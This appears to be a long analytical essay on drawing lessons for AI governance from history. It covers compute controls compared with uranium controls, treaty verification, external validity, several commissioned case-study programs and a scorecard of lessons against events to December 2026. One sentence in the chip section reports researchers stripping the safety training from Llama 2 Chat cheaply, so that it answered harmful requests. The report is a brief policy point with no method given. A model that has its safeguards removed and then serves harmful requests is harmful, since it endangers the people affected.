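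Hesse had already required that the new case not lack any "essential" property of the old one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that which properties are essential depends on the conclusion being drawn. For example, uranium's radioactivity matters for a conclusion about inspections but not for one about liability.

### A disanalogy audit

A researcher can combine these ideas into a disanalogy audit. The name is only a description, as the field has no standard procedure for this check. One workable version has six steps:

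1. State the lesson in one sentence, including the outcome it promises.
2. Write out the mechanism as a chain of links, as in process tracing.
3. List what each link needs in order to work.
4. Check each need against AI as it is today, and date the evidence.
5. Mark each need met, unmet or unknown.
6. Keep the lesson if AI meets every need. Narrow it if an unmet need matters only in some circumstances, and drop it if an unmet need breaks the chain everywhere.

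The researcher should finish the third step before looking at AI, to avoid leaving out inconvenient needs. A sceptic can also help by adding to the list. If it is unknown whether AI meets a need, that need should never count as met. A lesson with several unknowns may be worth investigating, but the analogy alone gives little reason to expect the lesson to work for AI.

### Chips and uranium

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compare training an AI model with enriching uranium. Enrichment plants turn mined and milled uranium into fuel or weapons material, and developers use factory-made chips to train models. Both processes are slow and expensive, and outsiders might be able to monitor them. Sastry and colleagues think that controls on nuclear material deserve some credit for the slow spread of nuclear weapons, and they find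 the analogy encouraging, though imperfect.

The lesson to check is that a few suppliers of a scarce input can stop others from building a dangerous technology by selling only to buyers who accept inspections. The table draws mainly on Sastry and colleagues, whose evidence on AI dates from February 2024. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

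| What the lesson needs | Nuclear weapons | AI | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders need a lot of the input | A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium | The most capable models need thousands of advanced chips, but matching an older model takes fewer each year | Met for the most capable models, unmet for the rest |
| Nobody can get the technology by copying it | Having the design of a bomb is often not enough to build one | Anyone with the weights can skip the training | Unmet |
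| There are few suppliers | Each controlled dual-use item has 6 to 59 manufacturers | Some steps in chip production depend on a single company | Met |
| Buyers can't replace the suppliers | Some states built weapons with help from illegal networks | Export controls encourage China to develop its own supply chain | Unknown |
| Buyers gain more than they lose by admitting inspectors | Most states accepted inspections and got civilian nuclear technology | Inspectors might expose commercial and military secrets | Unknown |
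| Inspectors can recognise misuse | The level of enrichment narrows down the possible uses | The same chips and models have many uses | Unknown |
| Hidden supplies come to light | Uranium is radioactive | Chips are not, though large data centres use a great deal of power | Unknown |

The strongest reason to doubt that the lesson carries over is that AI models can be copied. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of a model's weights, which lets someone with moderate expertise avoid the cost of training. Users can also alter a released model. With one chip and $200, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which then answered most harmful requests. By late 2026 the best models with public weights were only months behind the leading closed ones. Even suppliers who controlled every new chip could not undo these releases or the changes users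 had made to the models.

The need for a lot of chips is also weaker than it was. Sastry and colleagues explain that controls work best when a given ability takes a lot of computing, computing is expensive, and it has to happen in a large data centre. Better algorithms, cheaper chips and ways of splitting training between sites are gradually weakening all three conditions. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need the most computing, so only a few developers will be able to train them. This still seemed right in December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that computing power was "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But a dangerous model remains dangerous after a better one exists, because the danger comes from what it can do.

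Misuse is also hard to recognise. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, notes that computing power set aside for climate modelling can equally support simulations for military planning. Hickey still considers computing power more promising than data or algorithms for telling civilian from military work.

The lesson therefore fails as stated, but a narrower version holds. Suppliers can delay others in training equally capable models as long as the most capable models need large data centres, few companies can make the chips, and nobody releases or steals the weights. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on chips may affect when others get a capability rather than whether they do, and that society would have to use the delay to prepare. The narrower version leaves out inspections because too many of the requirements for them are unknown. Governments would also have to make sure that AI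 companies protect their weights from theft, a task that has little to do with uranium.

### Whether inspectors could verify an AI treaty

Baker examines the unknowns about inspection more closely. He considers treaties that would regulate the training of models on large numbers of specialised chips. States would verify compliance through mechanisms built into the chips, such as a tamper-evident log.

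For each likely difficulty in verifying an AI treaty, Baker looks for a nuclear agreement in which states managed something at least as hard. For example, states might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons. They might also object to inspectors near secret equipment. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their design. Baker concludes that, "with certain preparations", the foreseeable difficulties would be ones states have managed before.

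This is a sensible answer to someone who says that no state would ever accept such inspections, but a lot depends on the preparations, which include developing private, secure and affordable ways to check chips. That is the hardest part of the problem, and an auditor would mark the need as unknown until somebody has built and tested such a method. Baker's argument identifies research worth funding, but it can't show that the research will succeed.

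Baker also takes precedents from different agreements. The disclosure of weapons bases comes from treaties between two superpowers, while the comparison of inspection costs comes from the worldwide non-proliferation system. States that accepted these burdens in separate treaties might not accept them all in one. Baker acknowledges that governments currently give AI security a low priority and would probably accept less costly verification for it.

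Checking whether a lesson carries over to AI can't make it more certain than the historical finding behind it, and the evidence that nuclear verification works is limited. Baker reports that the strongest verification system for each type of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, but few states are known to have tried to cheat under those systems. The Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider powers to look for secret facilities, has been tested against only one known weapons programme, Iran's. The agency discovered undeclared activities there but not their details.

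### Scope conditions and external validity

The narrower lesson about chips applies only while training needs large data centres, there are few chipmakers, and the weights stay secret. Researchers call stated limits on where a finding applies scope conditions. Setting out these limits is part of establishing external validity, the degree to which a finding holds outside the cases studied.

Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, distinguish between extending a finding to the population its sample came from (generalizability) and extending it to a different population (transportability). If a researcher studies near misses in four industries with rare but severe accidents, applying the result to other such industries is a question of generalizability. Applying it to AI companies is a question of transportability, unless the population from which the cases were drawn included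 AI companies. Findley and colleagues consider transportability generally harder to establish.

They list six things that may differ between the study and its target. For a finding that protecting staff who report near misses helped airlines correct hazards sooner, the questions might be these:

| Dimension | Question about AI companies |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | Do staff stay silent because they fear punishment, or for some other reason? |
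| Setting | Can a regulator order a correction? |
| Treatment (the condition under study) | Would a company's own promise reassure staff as much as a law? |
| Outcome | Does a corrected hazard stay corrected when the company trains its next model? |
| Units | Can engineers at AI companies recognise a near miss as easily as pilots can? |
| Time | Does the finding still hold if products change every few months? |

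Checking the dimensions one at a time isn't enough, because they can interact. Findley and colleagues imagine a survey experiment on how an aid programme affected social trust in Liberia in 2000. The result might hold in 2020, or for a different measure of trust, but not when both the year and the measure change. A researcher who applies a lesson from airlines to AI companies changes nearly every dimension at once. The best protection is to understand the mechanism behind the lesson. *External Validity and Evidence Accumulation* (Slough and Tyson, 2024) also treats mechanisms as central to what carries over between contexts.

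Historical studies seldom check whether their lessons carry over. Findley and colleagues examined more than 1,000 randomly chosen articles from 12 social science journals. About 65 percent mentioned external validity directly or indirectly, but very few had a section on it.

### How a lesson expires

A researcher who ignores time assumes that the effect and the population will stay the same, and that researchers can already identify and measure everything else that matters. Findley and colleagues call these assumptions untenable.

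Nuclear inspections show what can happen when assumptions go out of date. The standard agreements of the 1970s allowed the IAEA to check the facilities that states declared, but gave it little power to look for secret ones. According to Baker, negotiators wrongly assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report any secret facility. They also assumed that most states could not produce nuclear fuel on their own, and that states would never accept more intrusive inspections. Baker judges that these two assumptions were true at the time, but not for long. Iraq then came close to a bomb by working in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited, and outsiders learned the extent of its programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. Each state had to agree separately to the remedy, the Additional Protocol, so it spread slowly and some states never adopted it.

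Assumptions about AI can become outdated much faster. In 2023 the Biden administration's executive order required developers to report on most models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, on the view that the largest training runs deserved the most attention. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that requires 10²⁶ training operations would require about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. Kaplan reported in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold would not have covered them.

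An audit should therefore include Neustadt and May's question about what evidence would change each presumption. For the narrower lesson about chips, the warning signs would include a leading model trained across many small sites, a new chipmaker outside the suppliers' control, and the theft of a leading model's weights. Change can also strengthen a lesson, for instance if engineers found a private way to check chips. *Knowledge Decays*, a paper on how social science findings go out of date, argues that quantitative description is much easier to keep current than causal knowledge. The researcher can thus leave the nuclear history alone and recheck the facts about AI every few months.

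### Rejecting too much and keeping too much

Critics sometimes reject a precedent because of a difference that doesn't matter. Anyone who rejects a lesson because of a difference should be able to say which step in the lesson's reasoning it undermines. Sastry and colleagues point out that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it processes data rather than being processed itself. The analogy is then less neat, but a supplier can refuse to sell centrifuges just as easily as uranium. Hatz lists other differences cited by critics of nuclear comparisons, including AI's wide range of uses and the large role of private companies. A wide range of uses makes it harder for inspectors to recognise misuse, but it doesn't increase the number of chipmakers.

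The opposite mistake is to defend a lesson by adding exceptions until it has no content. Suppose someone claims that controls on chips stop the spread of dangerous AI. When told that some models have public weights, they exclude models that anyone can download. They then exclude small specialised models, because AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than a hundredth of the computing used for GPT-4. If they also exclude countries that make their own chips and developers with unusually good algorithms, the claim covers only the people whom controls stop, which makes it true by definition.

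Narrowing a lesson is legitimate if the limits come from its mechanism and the remaining claim could still be false. The narrower lesson about chips would be wrong if suppliers cut off a developer and it still trained a model as good as the leaders' without delay and without copying anyone's weights. This should count against the lesson even if the developer used smuggled chips, because the lesson depends on suppliers being able to control who gets chips.

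## Commissioning a set of case studies: what published programs did

One researcher can take a question through all of these steps, but a funder who wants ten or forty cases has to divide the work. Someone chooses the cases and sets the questions, other people write the studies, and someone draws conclusions from the whole set. Six projects on AI governance between 2023 and 2025 divided this work differently, which affected what each could conclude.

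### Forty studies without a synthesis

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked for case studies of standards that companies follow for the sake of social welfare, such as rules on laboratory safety or the treatment of farm animals. He wanted to know how to make safety standards work for AI companies. Open Philanthropy funded the project, which paid at least $75 an hour for up to 50 hours a study by default. Applicants didn't need to know the subject beforehand. They could read, search the web, interview people and use language models to find leads, but Karnofsky preferred them to cite more reliable sources. He had read in one model's output that the strictest level of laboratory containment originated at the Asilomar conference, but he found no source for this, and a specialist was fairly sure it was false.

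Karnofsky wanted case studies of demanding standards for dangerous activities, especially cases where auditors have to judge risks that are hard to see and where a voluntary standard later influenced the law. He also invited studies of failures, such as bond credit ratings, which had led supposedly cautious institutions to take on too much risk. One of his main questions was why some standards become widely adopted, and he proposed to answer it by studying "existing widely-adopted standards". But to answer it, a researcher also needs to study standards that few companies adopted.

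The call had a good list of questions. Who writes and revises the standard? How much access do auditors get, and how do they avoid being fooled? What happens to a company that stops complying? Did the standard come before or after the harm? But authors did not have to answer them all, so a reader can't count on finding the same facts in every study.

Karnofsky published a list of 40 studies in 2024, covering topics such as biosafety, nuclear power, bank capital rules, fair trade, drug testing in boxing and NASA's precautions against hypothetical life on the Moon. A few aren't historical cases, such as a paper on how to withdraw AI models after release. One author wrote six of the 40. None of the titles mentions credit ratings, but some authors kept their studies private, so the full set may contain more failures than the published list.

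Karnofsky had planned to write up some reflections on the studies, but these were taking too long, so he published only the list. No synthesis seems to have appeared since. The studies can still suggest ideas, and Karnofsky found them informative. They are much less useful for comparison, because a reader would first have to find out which questions each author had answered. Robert Dahl had a similar problem with his book on political opposition, but he did write the final chapters.

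### A company studies how to regulate companies like itself

Microsoft would have to obey many of the rules that its case studies discuss. It began its first set in 2023, when people kept comparing AI with international bodies such as the IAEA. For Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), the company found experts through research and colleagues' referrals, invited them to its headquarters for a day in October 2023, and asked each for a chapter. The book has five case studies:

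- the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO)
- CERN, the European particle physics laboratory
- the IAEA
- the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments
- a group of financial bodies, including the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering

Some authors had worked in the institutions they described. Microsoft had a former director general write about CERN, and a vice-chair and a lead author write about the IPCC. They know things that outsiders don't, but like the Asilomar organisers Grace interviewed, they were assessing work they had helped to run.

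Microsoft's staff wrote the synthesis. They decided that asking which functions AI governance needs was more useful than asking which institution it should copy, and they named four functions: monitoring global risks, setting standards, building scientific consensus, and widening access to resources. In Microsoft's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* (2025), the company's policy director Amanda Craig Deckard said of the institutions' functions that "they all sort of apply". If every case is relevant, the comparison gives little help in choosing between them. The institutions studied also all still exist. Including a failed proposal, such as the Baruch Plan, might have shown which functions states refuse to hand over.

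Microsoft's book is more informative about enforcement. FATF has no treaty behind it, but its members review one another closely, and countries that fall short suffer commercially. ICAO has a treaty and audits safety, but it leaves it to member states to restrict access to their markets. If the book describes FATF correctly, that one case is enough to show that intensive monitoring doesn't require a treaty.

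Microsoft then discussed the book at more than a dozen events. Smith and Crampton (2024), in *Global governance*, report that experts there wanted policy to rest on stronger science. Participants also asked why the company had not studied pharmaceuticals or cybersecurity. Microsoft included both in a second set of case studies, on the narrower subject of testing, which covers eight fields. The other six are civil aviation, bank stress tests, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience and nuclear energy. Work began in December 2024, and Microsoft collected its recommendations in a white paper, *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, in August 2025.

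Craig Deckard gave two slightly different accounts of how Microsoft chose the new fields. In the first episode of the podcast, he said genome editing came from the company's own reading, but in the last he said all of Microsoft's additions came from feedback. A written selection rule would have prevented this discrepancy.

The second set's main conclusion is that every testing regime trades some goals, such as safety, against others, such as speed and innovation. According to Microsoft, aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals have strict tests before a product can be used, which give strong assurance but are expensive and slow to change. Cybersecurity and bank stress testing, by contrast, are more adaptive and use tests largely to learn about risks. The genome editing and nanoscience cases suggest that some risks become clear only in a particular use. For AI, Microsoft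 recommends testing both models and the products built on them. It also wants clearer definitions of what each test measures, standard methods, and results that people can interpret.

The contrast between drugs and software surprised Craig Deckard most. Regulators sometimes require drug companies to keep testing a drug after it goes on sale, but the companies don't always do it, partly because incentives and regulators' resources are concentrated on testing before sale. Software has had less testing before release, and the industry instead developed ways to reward outsiders who report flaws. Deckard suggests that emphasis on one stage draws effort away from the other. That is reasonable, but a simpler difference could explain both patterns, since a company can fix software after selling it but can't take back a pill that someone has swallowed.

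A company that commissions evidence about its own regulation can influence the result without anyone writing anything false. Microsoft chose the fields and the experts, and wrote the syntheses. It has an obvious reason to welcome the conclusion that strict testing before release is slow and hard to undo. But some of its proposals would impose duties on Microsoft. The 2024 book recommends that developers notify governments when they train highly capable models, and that governments license suppliers of computing power for AI, which include Microsoft. The company also published the studies under the experts' names, so readers can check the summaries against them. A stronger safeguard would be to pay someone with no connection to Microsoft to write a second synthesis from the same studies.

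The same safeguard would suit other funders. Karnofsky's project, for example, began from the hope that AI safety standards would succeed, and that hope could make some precedents seem more persuasive than others.

### Valuable technologies that people held back from

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. Researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, then pick a promising one and answer a standard set of questions about it. In October 2023 the project's page still listed the guide to these questions as "forthcoming".

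AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three case studies by the researcher Jeffrey Heninger.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, here cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight | $1–10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1–10 billion a year | Climate scientists and activists prevented research |
| Nuclear power | In some countries, tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year | Bans, and safety oversight that made American plants ten times as expensive to build |
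| Covid vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Many thousands of lives, and billions or trillions of dollars | Ethical concerns, enforced by review boards |

The summary's main lesson is that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when enforceable rules support them. Scientists seem especially influential early on. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold in two years. Limits on use can also slow a technology's development. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as companies built more of them until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to reduce construction and builders had fewer chances to learn. Regulators are also cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good.

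The main uncertainty in the summary is whether anyone could have captured the value. If a technology is worth $1 trillion to the world but no company or government could keep more than 1 percent of that, each stood to gain at most $10 billion. Pfizer would have gained little from selling its covid vaccine two months earlier, because demand was not changing that quickly. Without a large private gain, these cases show only that people often neglect projects whose benefits go to others, which is much less surprising.

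Some countries probably did have an incentive to try geoengineering. Even at the lowest estimate of its benefit and the highest estimate of its cost, a country that received more than 1 percent of the benefit would gain overall, and several countries are large enough to receive that much. But those with the most to gain cited a lack of research into whether it would work and be safe. A country that fears a scheme will fail or damage its own climate is protecting itself, and the project's definition covers only concern about harm to others.

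By definition, the project also leaves out cases where people gave in to the temptation, although suitable comparisons are easy to find. France built many nuclear plants while Italy banned them, and between 1970 and 2018 researchers ran at least 60 trials that deliberately infected volunteers. If opponents raised the same ethical concerns about the earlier trials, something else must explain why the covid trials came so late.

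AI Impacts cautions that the lessons may not all apply to AI. Inspectors can easily recognise a nuclear plant, but they may be unable to tell a data centre training an AI model from one updating a search engine. Partial restraint may not be enough if a single AI system could endanger the whole world. AI Impacts also expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. If so, the temptation to develop it will be stronger than in at least two of the three cases.

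### Missed opportunities, chosen for California

Governor Gavin Newsom requested the California report in September 2024, after vetoing SB 1047, a bill to regulate advanced AI models. Bommasani and colleagues, academics writing in their own capacity, examine three cases at length: the early internet, tobacco, and energy companies' research on climate change. Unlike most of these projects, the report gives both a selection rule and its sources. They looked for critical junctures, moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. They read newspapers, journal articles and government documents from the time, as well as later scholarship.

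The tobacco and energy cases show that a company may conceal what it knows, so outsiders need to verify its claims. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in public they stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, but the company called such projections speculative. These cases can't show how often companies conceal what they know, because researchers mostly study concealment that has already been exposed. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not attributing the same motives to AI companies.

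The internet case is weaker. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself onto 5 to 10 percent of all machines connected to the internet within a day. The report argues that researchers had identified the weaknesses decades earlier, and that policymakers missed the chance to secure the internet before its design became fixed. Its evidence includes a 1976 article that documented 339 computer crimes.

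The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) calls this "really bad history". The review points out that the Internet Protocol, the basic rules for sending data across the internet, was not defined until about 1981. The crimes in the article therefore can't have involved the internet, and the article blamed operating systems. The final report, published three months after the draft, still says "decades earlier", although its source appeared only twelve years before the worm. Twenty-four experts reviewed the draft, but none is listed as being in a history department.

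The critics also doubt the counterfactual. They argue that early controls would have protected telephone companies from competition and produced a worse network, and they note that a government-led attempt to design an open network failed. Their argument also relies on a long causal chain, and one failed attempt does little to support it. A narrower claim could still hold, which is that policymakers missed an opportunity after the worm, when the weaknesses were widely known and the internet was not yet a mass commercial network. To show this, a historian would need to find out which repairs engineers proposed, what they would have cost and who turned them down.

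The selection rule makes this kind of error more likely. Someone who looks for moments when regulation could have helped will find that early action matters, and will miss cases where it was unnecessary. The report includes short accounts of three successes (pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts), but recombinant DNA, where the feared dangers turned out not to be real, would have been a harder test of that finding.

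Three of these projects concluded that early choices last, but they drew different advice from it. A specialist on farm animals told Karnofsky that the first version of a standard may matter most, because people who revise it try to keep the companies that already take part. Microsoft warns that governments find strict rules hard to relax later, which is a reason to start carefully. The California report's warning that weak security becomes permanent is instead a reason to start early. To choose between these two approaches, policymakers need to know how often people have reversed early choices in each direction. The FDA, for example, relaxed its rules for the twelve types of medical device that Rogers studied.

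### A workshop with and without history

RAND, which had also published Vermeer's comparison of four technologies, used history differently in June 2024, when it held a one-day workshop with the Long Run Institute. The workshop combined historical cases with backcasting, in which people imagine a desirable future and reason back to how it came about. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the workshop. A RAND research centre established with a private gift paid for the work.

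The twelve participants included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress, and most already had links to one of the organisers. They split into two groups, each with its own scenario for 2045. In one scenario, AI supports direct democracy and small local businesses. In the other, people with and without AI enhancements live in harmony. Each group spent the morning working out how its future might have come about. Over lunch, the organisers presented three cases: machines that replaced workers, the booms and crashes that followed technologies such as electricity, and the monopolies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The groups then revised their accounts.

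The participants mostly criticised the scenarios in the morning and talked more broadly about institutions, regulation and monopoly in the afternoon. One group noted that large AI companies had proposed licensing regimes that could look like "naked attempts at regulatory capture", a suspicion that also applies to Microsoft's proposal.

Lempert and colleagues think the historical cases helped broaden the discussion. They may have, but the participants had spent the morning criticising a scenario and might have moved on to larger questions in the afternoon anyway. The organisers did not formally evaluate the effect. They suggest running several workshops, giving the historical cases to only some of them, and comparing the discussions, which would be a good test. Participants also used history loosely in conversation. Some said that regulation had killed innovation in the railroads, while others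 blamed trade unions.

### The six designs compared

No project is known to have had two people code the same cases independently, so the "Checks" column lists any other checks each project had.

| Project | Selection rule | Negative cases | Common questions | Primary sources | Checks | Main stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Demanding standards that resemble possible AI ones | Invited | Long list, but optional | Optional | No second coder required | No case is a perfect analogy |
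| Microsoft, 2024 | Bodies that people already compared with AI | None | Functions identified afterwards | Some authors had worked in the institutions | Expert workshop | Each body belongs to its own time |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Feedback and the company's own reading | No field without testing | One shared subject | Experts' own studies | Expert workshop | No analogy fits perfectly |
| AI Impacts | Restraint despite a strong incentive | Excluded by definition | Guide planned | Not specified | None in the stated method | Perhaps nobody could capture the value |
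| California | Moments when regulation could have mattered | Three long failures, three short successes | A separate lesson from each case | Yes | 24 reviewers, public feedback | AI companies may have different motives |
| RAND and Long Run Institute | Possible relevance to AI | Not a criterion | Separate questions for each case | 30-page briefing | Two reviewers | No formal evaluation |

The programs were weakest at using common questions across their case studies. Karnofsky's list came closest to a structured comparison, and making about ten of its questions compulsory would have taken almost no extra effort.

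### What a commissioner should require

A commissioner can prevent most of these problems in the contract, before anyone starts writing.

1. Define the outcome and the case universe first, and ask someone outside the project to list the failures. If authors choose their own subjects, reserve a share of the money for cases where the outcome did not occur.
2. Set a short list of compulsory questions. Try them on two very different cases, revise them, and then keep them fixed.
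3. Have a second person answer the main questions from the same sources without seeing the first person's answers. Karnofsky's list happens to include two studies of the US Federal Aviation Administration by different authors, which would be a good place to begin.
4. Pay a historian of the period to check the claims that matter most. This might have caught the problem with "decades earlier".
5. Appoint and pay the author of the synthesis at the start, with a deadline. If the funder has a stake in the conclusion, someone else should write it.
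6. Publish every study, including the ones that don't support the synthesis. Authors should agree to this before they are hired.
7. Keep claims about AI in a separate, dated section, so that others can update them without redoing the history.

These requirements need not cost more if the commissioner accepts fewer cases. At Karnofsky's default of 50 hours, 40 studies take 2,000 hours and cost $150,000 at the lowest rate. The same hours could be divided like this:

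| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Sixteen studies, 80 hours each | 1,280 |
| A second coder, 15 hours a case | 240 |
| A historian's review, 10 hours a case | 160 |
| Synthesis | 320 |
| **Total** | **2,000** |

Historians may charge more than $75 an hour, which would mean dropping a case or two. Sixteen cases are too few for most statistical work but enough for a structured comparison. Whoever writes the synthesis would have eight full-time weeks to do it.

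## How the lessons have fared since 2017

Most historical studies written for AI policy end with a lesson, and by December 2026 some of these lessons were old enough to check against later events. If the method works, people who believed the lessons in 2021 or 2023 should have anticipated the next few years better than people who had never read them.

### Rules for scoring

Almost any lesson can look right in hindsight, so the rules have to come first. A lesson is tested only if it has a publication date earlier than the events that would test it. For example, the claim that transformative technologies open brief windows for ambitious proposals cannot fairly be tested against the events of 2023, because Hatz's wording of it dates from 2025. That wording rests partly on Allen and Chan's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017). According to Hatz, Allen and Chan's review of nuclear,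 aerospace, cyber and biological technology emphasises goals, such as preserving American leadership and limiting catastrophic risk. Meeting or missing such goals would not show that Allen and Chan had read history correctly, so the table below omits their work.

Each lesson that qualifies gets one of four marks:

- Borne out: events matched the lesson when they could have gone otherwise.
- Contradicted: events went the other way.
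- Untested: the circumstances that the lesson depends on have not arisen, or it is too early to see the result.
- Too vague to score: no plausible event would clearly count against it.

Vague lessons stay in the table, because leaving them out would hide how common they are.

A match between a lesson and a later event is weak evidence for the lesson until the scorer has checked whether the mechanism the author described operated, whether a base rate would have predicted the event just as well, and whether people brought the event about because they had read the lesson.

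Checking base rates often makes the most difference. Suppose a lesson implies that a new law is certain, but a technology as widely used as AI had a 90 percent chance of getting one even if the lesson is wrong. By the Bayesian formula used in process tracing, seeing the law multiplies the odds that the lesson is right by only 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1.

### The record to December 2026

AI researchers began writing rules for themselves before most of the public was worried. In January 2017 a group of them met at Asilomar, the site of the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA, and agreed on 23 principles for AI. Concern spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In May 2023 leading scientists and executives signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That July, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release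 and protect the model weights. Four of the seven also founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

Three American states then passed laws. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes two of them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will also require safety frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), calls Illinois's SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028.

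The federal government changed direction twice. President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's order in January 2025, and in June 2026 he issued his own, which called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes what followed as a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of a model at the government's request.

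Internationally, there have been more talks than commitments. In November 2024, according to the White House, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. When Trump met Xi in Shenzhen that November, he said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) notes that he gave no details. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat (2026) reports that they gave experts two years to write the text and left open whether it would be binding.

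On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) that no incident prompted the delay.

### Eight lessons and their scores

Six of the eight lessons come from studies of self-governance, restrained technologies, the atomic bomb, the Baruch Plan and arms control. The other two come from articles published in June 2023, when many people were proposing an "IAEA for AI". Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, reject the idea on technical grounds. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, raises the political objection that states do not yet agree on what the danger is.

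| Lesson | Score | Did the mechanism operate? | Would a base rate have done as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loke, 2021: self-governance is "more likely to occur when risks are somewhat prominent" | Borne out, weakly | Partly, since the White House asked for the 2023 commitments | Nearly, since researchers were already writing principles in 2017 |
| Loke, 2021: "governments usually step in to develop and codify rules" | Borne out in American states | Yes, laws now require frameworks that companies had invented | Yes for some kind of law, no for this kind |
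| AI Impacts, 2023: scientists have "particularly high leverage in steering technological development at early stages" | Untested | AI was past its early stages by 2023 | No usable base rate |
| Ord, 2022: "Rival teams would then be only just behind" | Untested | No company is known to have had the security that the claim assumes | Yes, rivals were already close in 2022 |
| Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021: radical proposals "may, in the right circumstances, gain traction" | Too vague | Nobody can say whether the circumstances have arisen | Yes, most such proposals fail |
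| Afina and Lewis, 2023: IAEA-style safeguards "would therefore not work for AI" | Untested | No state has tried them | Yes, states rarely create inspectorates |
| Scharre and Lamberth, 2022: states "may be able to agree to limit specific military applications" | Untested | Leaders have agreed on a principle, with no evidence of restraint yet | Yes, if cheap promises count |
| Stewart, 2023: consensus on a threat "is necessary before states will take collective action" | Too vague | It depends on what counts as consensus | Not applicable |

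None of the eight lessons was contradicted, but this is weaker evidence for them than it may seem. Five of the quotations contain "may", "seem", "usually" or "more likely", or come from a sentence that does, and almost nothing could contradict a claim worded that way. Careful historians have good reason to hedge, but a policymaker learns little when a hedged claim is not contradicted.

### When private rules became law

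Loke's claim that governments usually codify private rules has held up best. But "usually" overstates the evidence, because Loke gives examples from only three of the six cases: the 1946 law on nuclear secrecy, the funding rules that followed Asilomar, and a standard for synthetic DNA that the US health department published after manufacturers had agreed on theirs. These are the cases where self-governance had worked, so it would be more accurate to say that governments codify private rules that succeed.

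The AI record fits this version fairly well. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and other leading companies followed. Two years later California made such frameworks compulsory. That interval falls between those of the earlier cases. The physicists' rules took about six years to become law, and the biologists' took about one year to become conditions of funding.

Base rates were reason enough to expect that somebody would regulate AI, but not that legislators would build their laws around documents the companies had designed, so those laws support Loke. The European Union is a counterexample. As Hatz notes, its AI Act draws on product safety law, and the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before any leading company had a framework to copy. The word "usually" in the lesson allows for an exception, but this one covers 27 countries, and the lesson seems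 more specific to the United States than its wording suggests.

In Loke's DNA case, the government's standard was weaker than either of the private standards that came before it. The state AI laws, by contrast, are stronger than the voluntary frameworks they followed, at least on paper. Companies could drop a voluntary framework whenever they liked, but California now requires them to have one, and Illinois will also require outside auditors. Each company still writes its own framework, though, so it may be able to weaken its commitments and still comply with the law.

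People who knew the history also helped bring about these laws. The California report used historical cases to argue for transparency, and when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, his office said the law was a response to the report's recommendations. Karnofsky had commissioned his 40 case studies partly to learn how voluntary standards come to influence the law. Loke's claim may still be true, but the AI case is no longer an independent test of it, because some of the people involved were trying to repeat the pattern.

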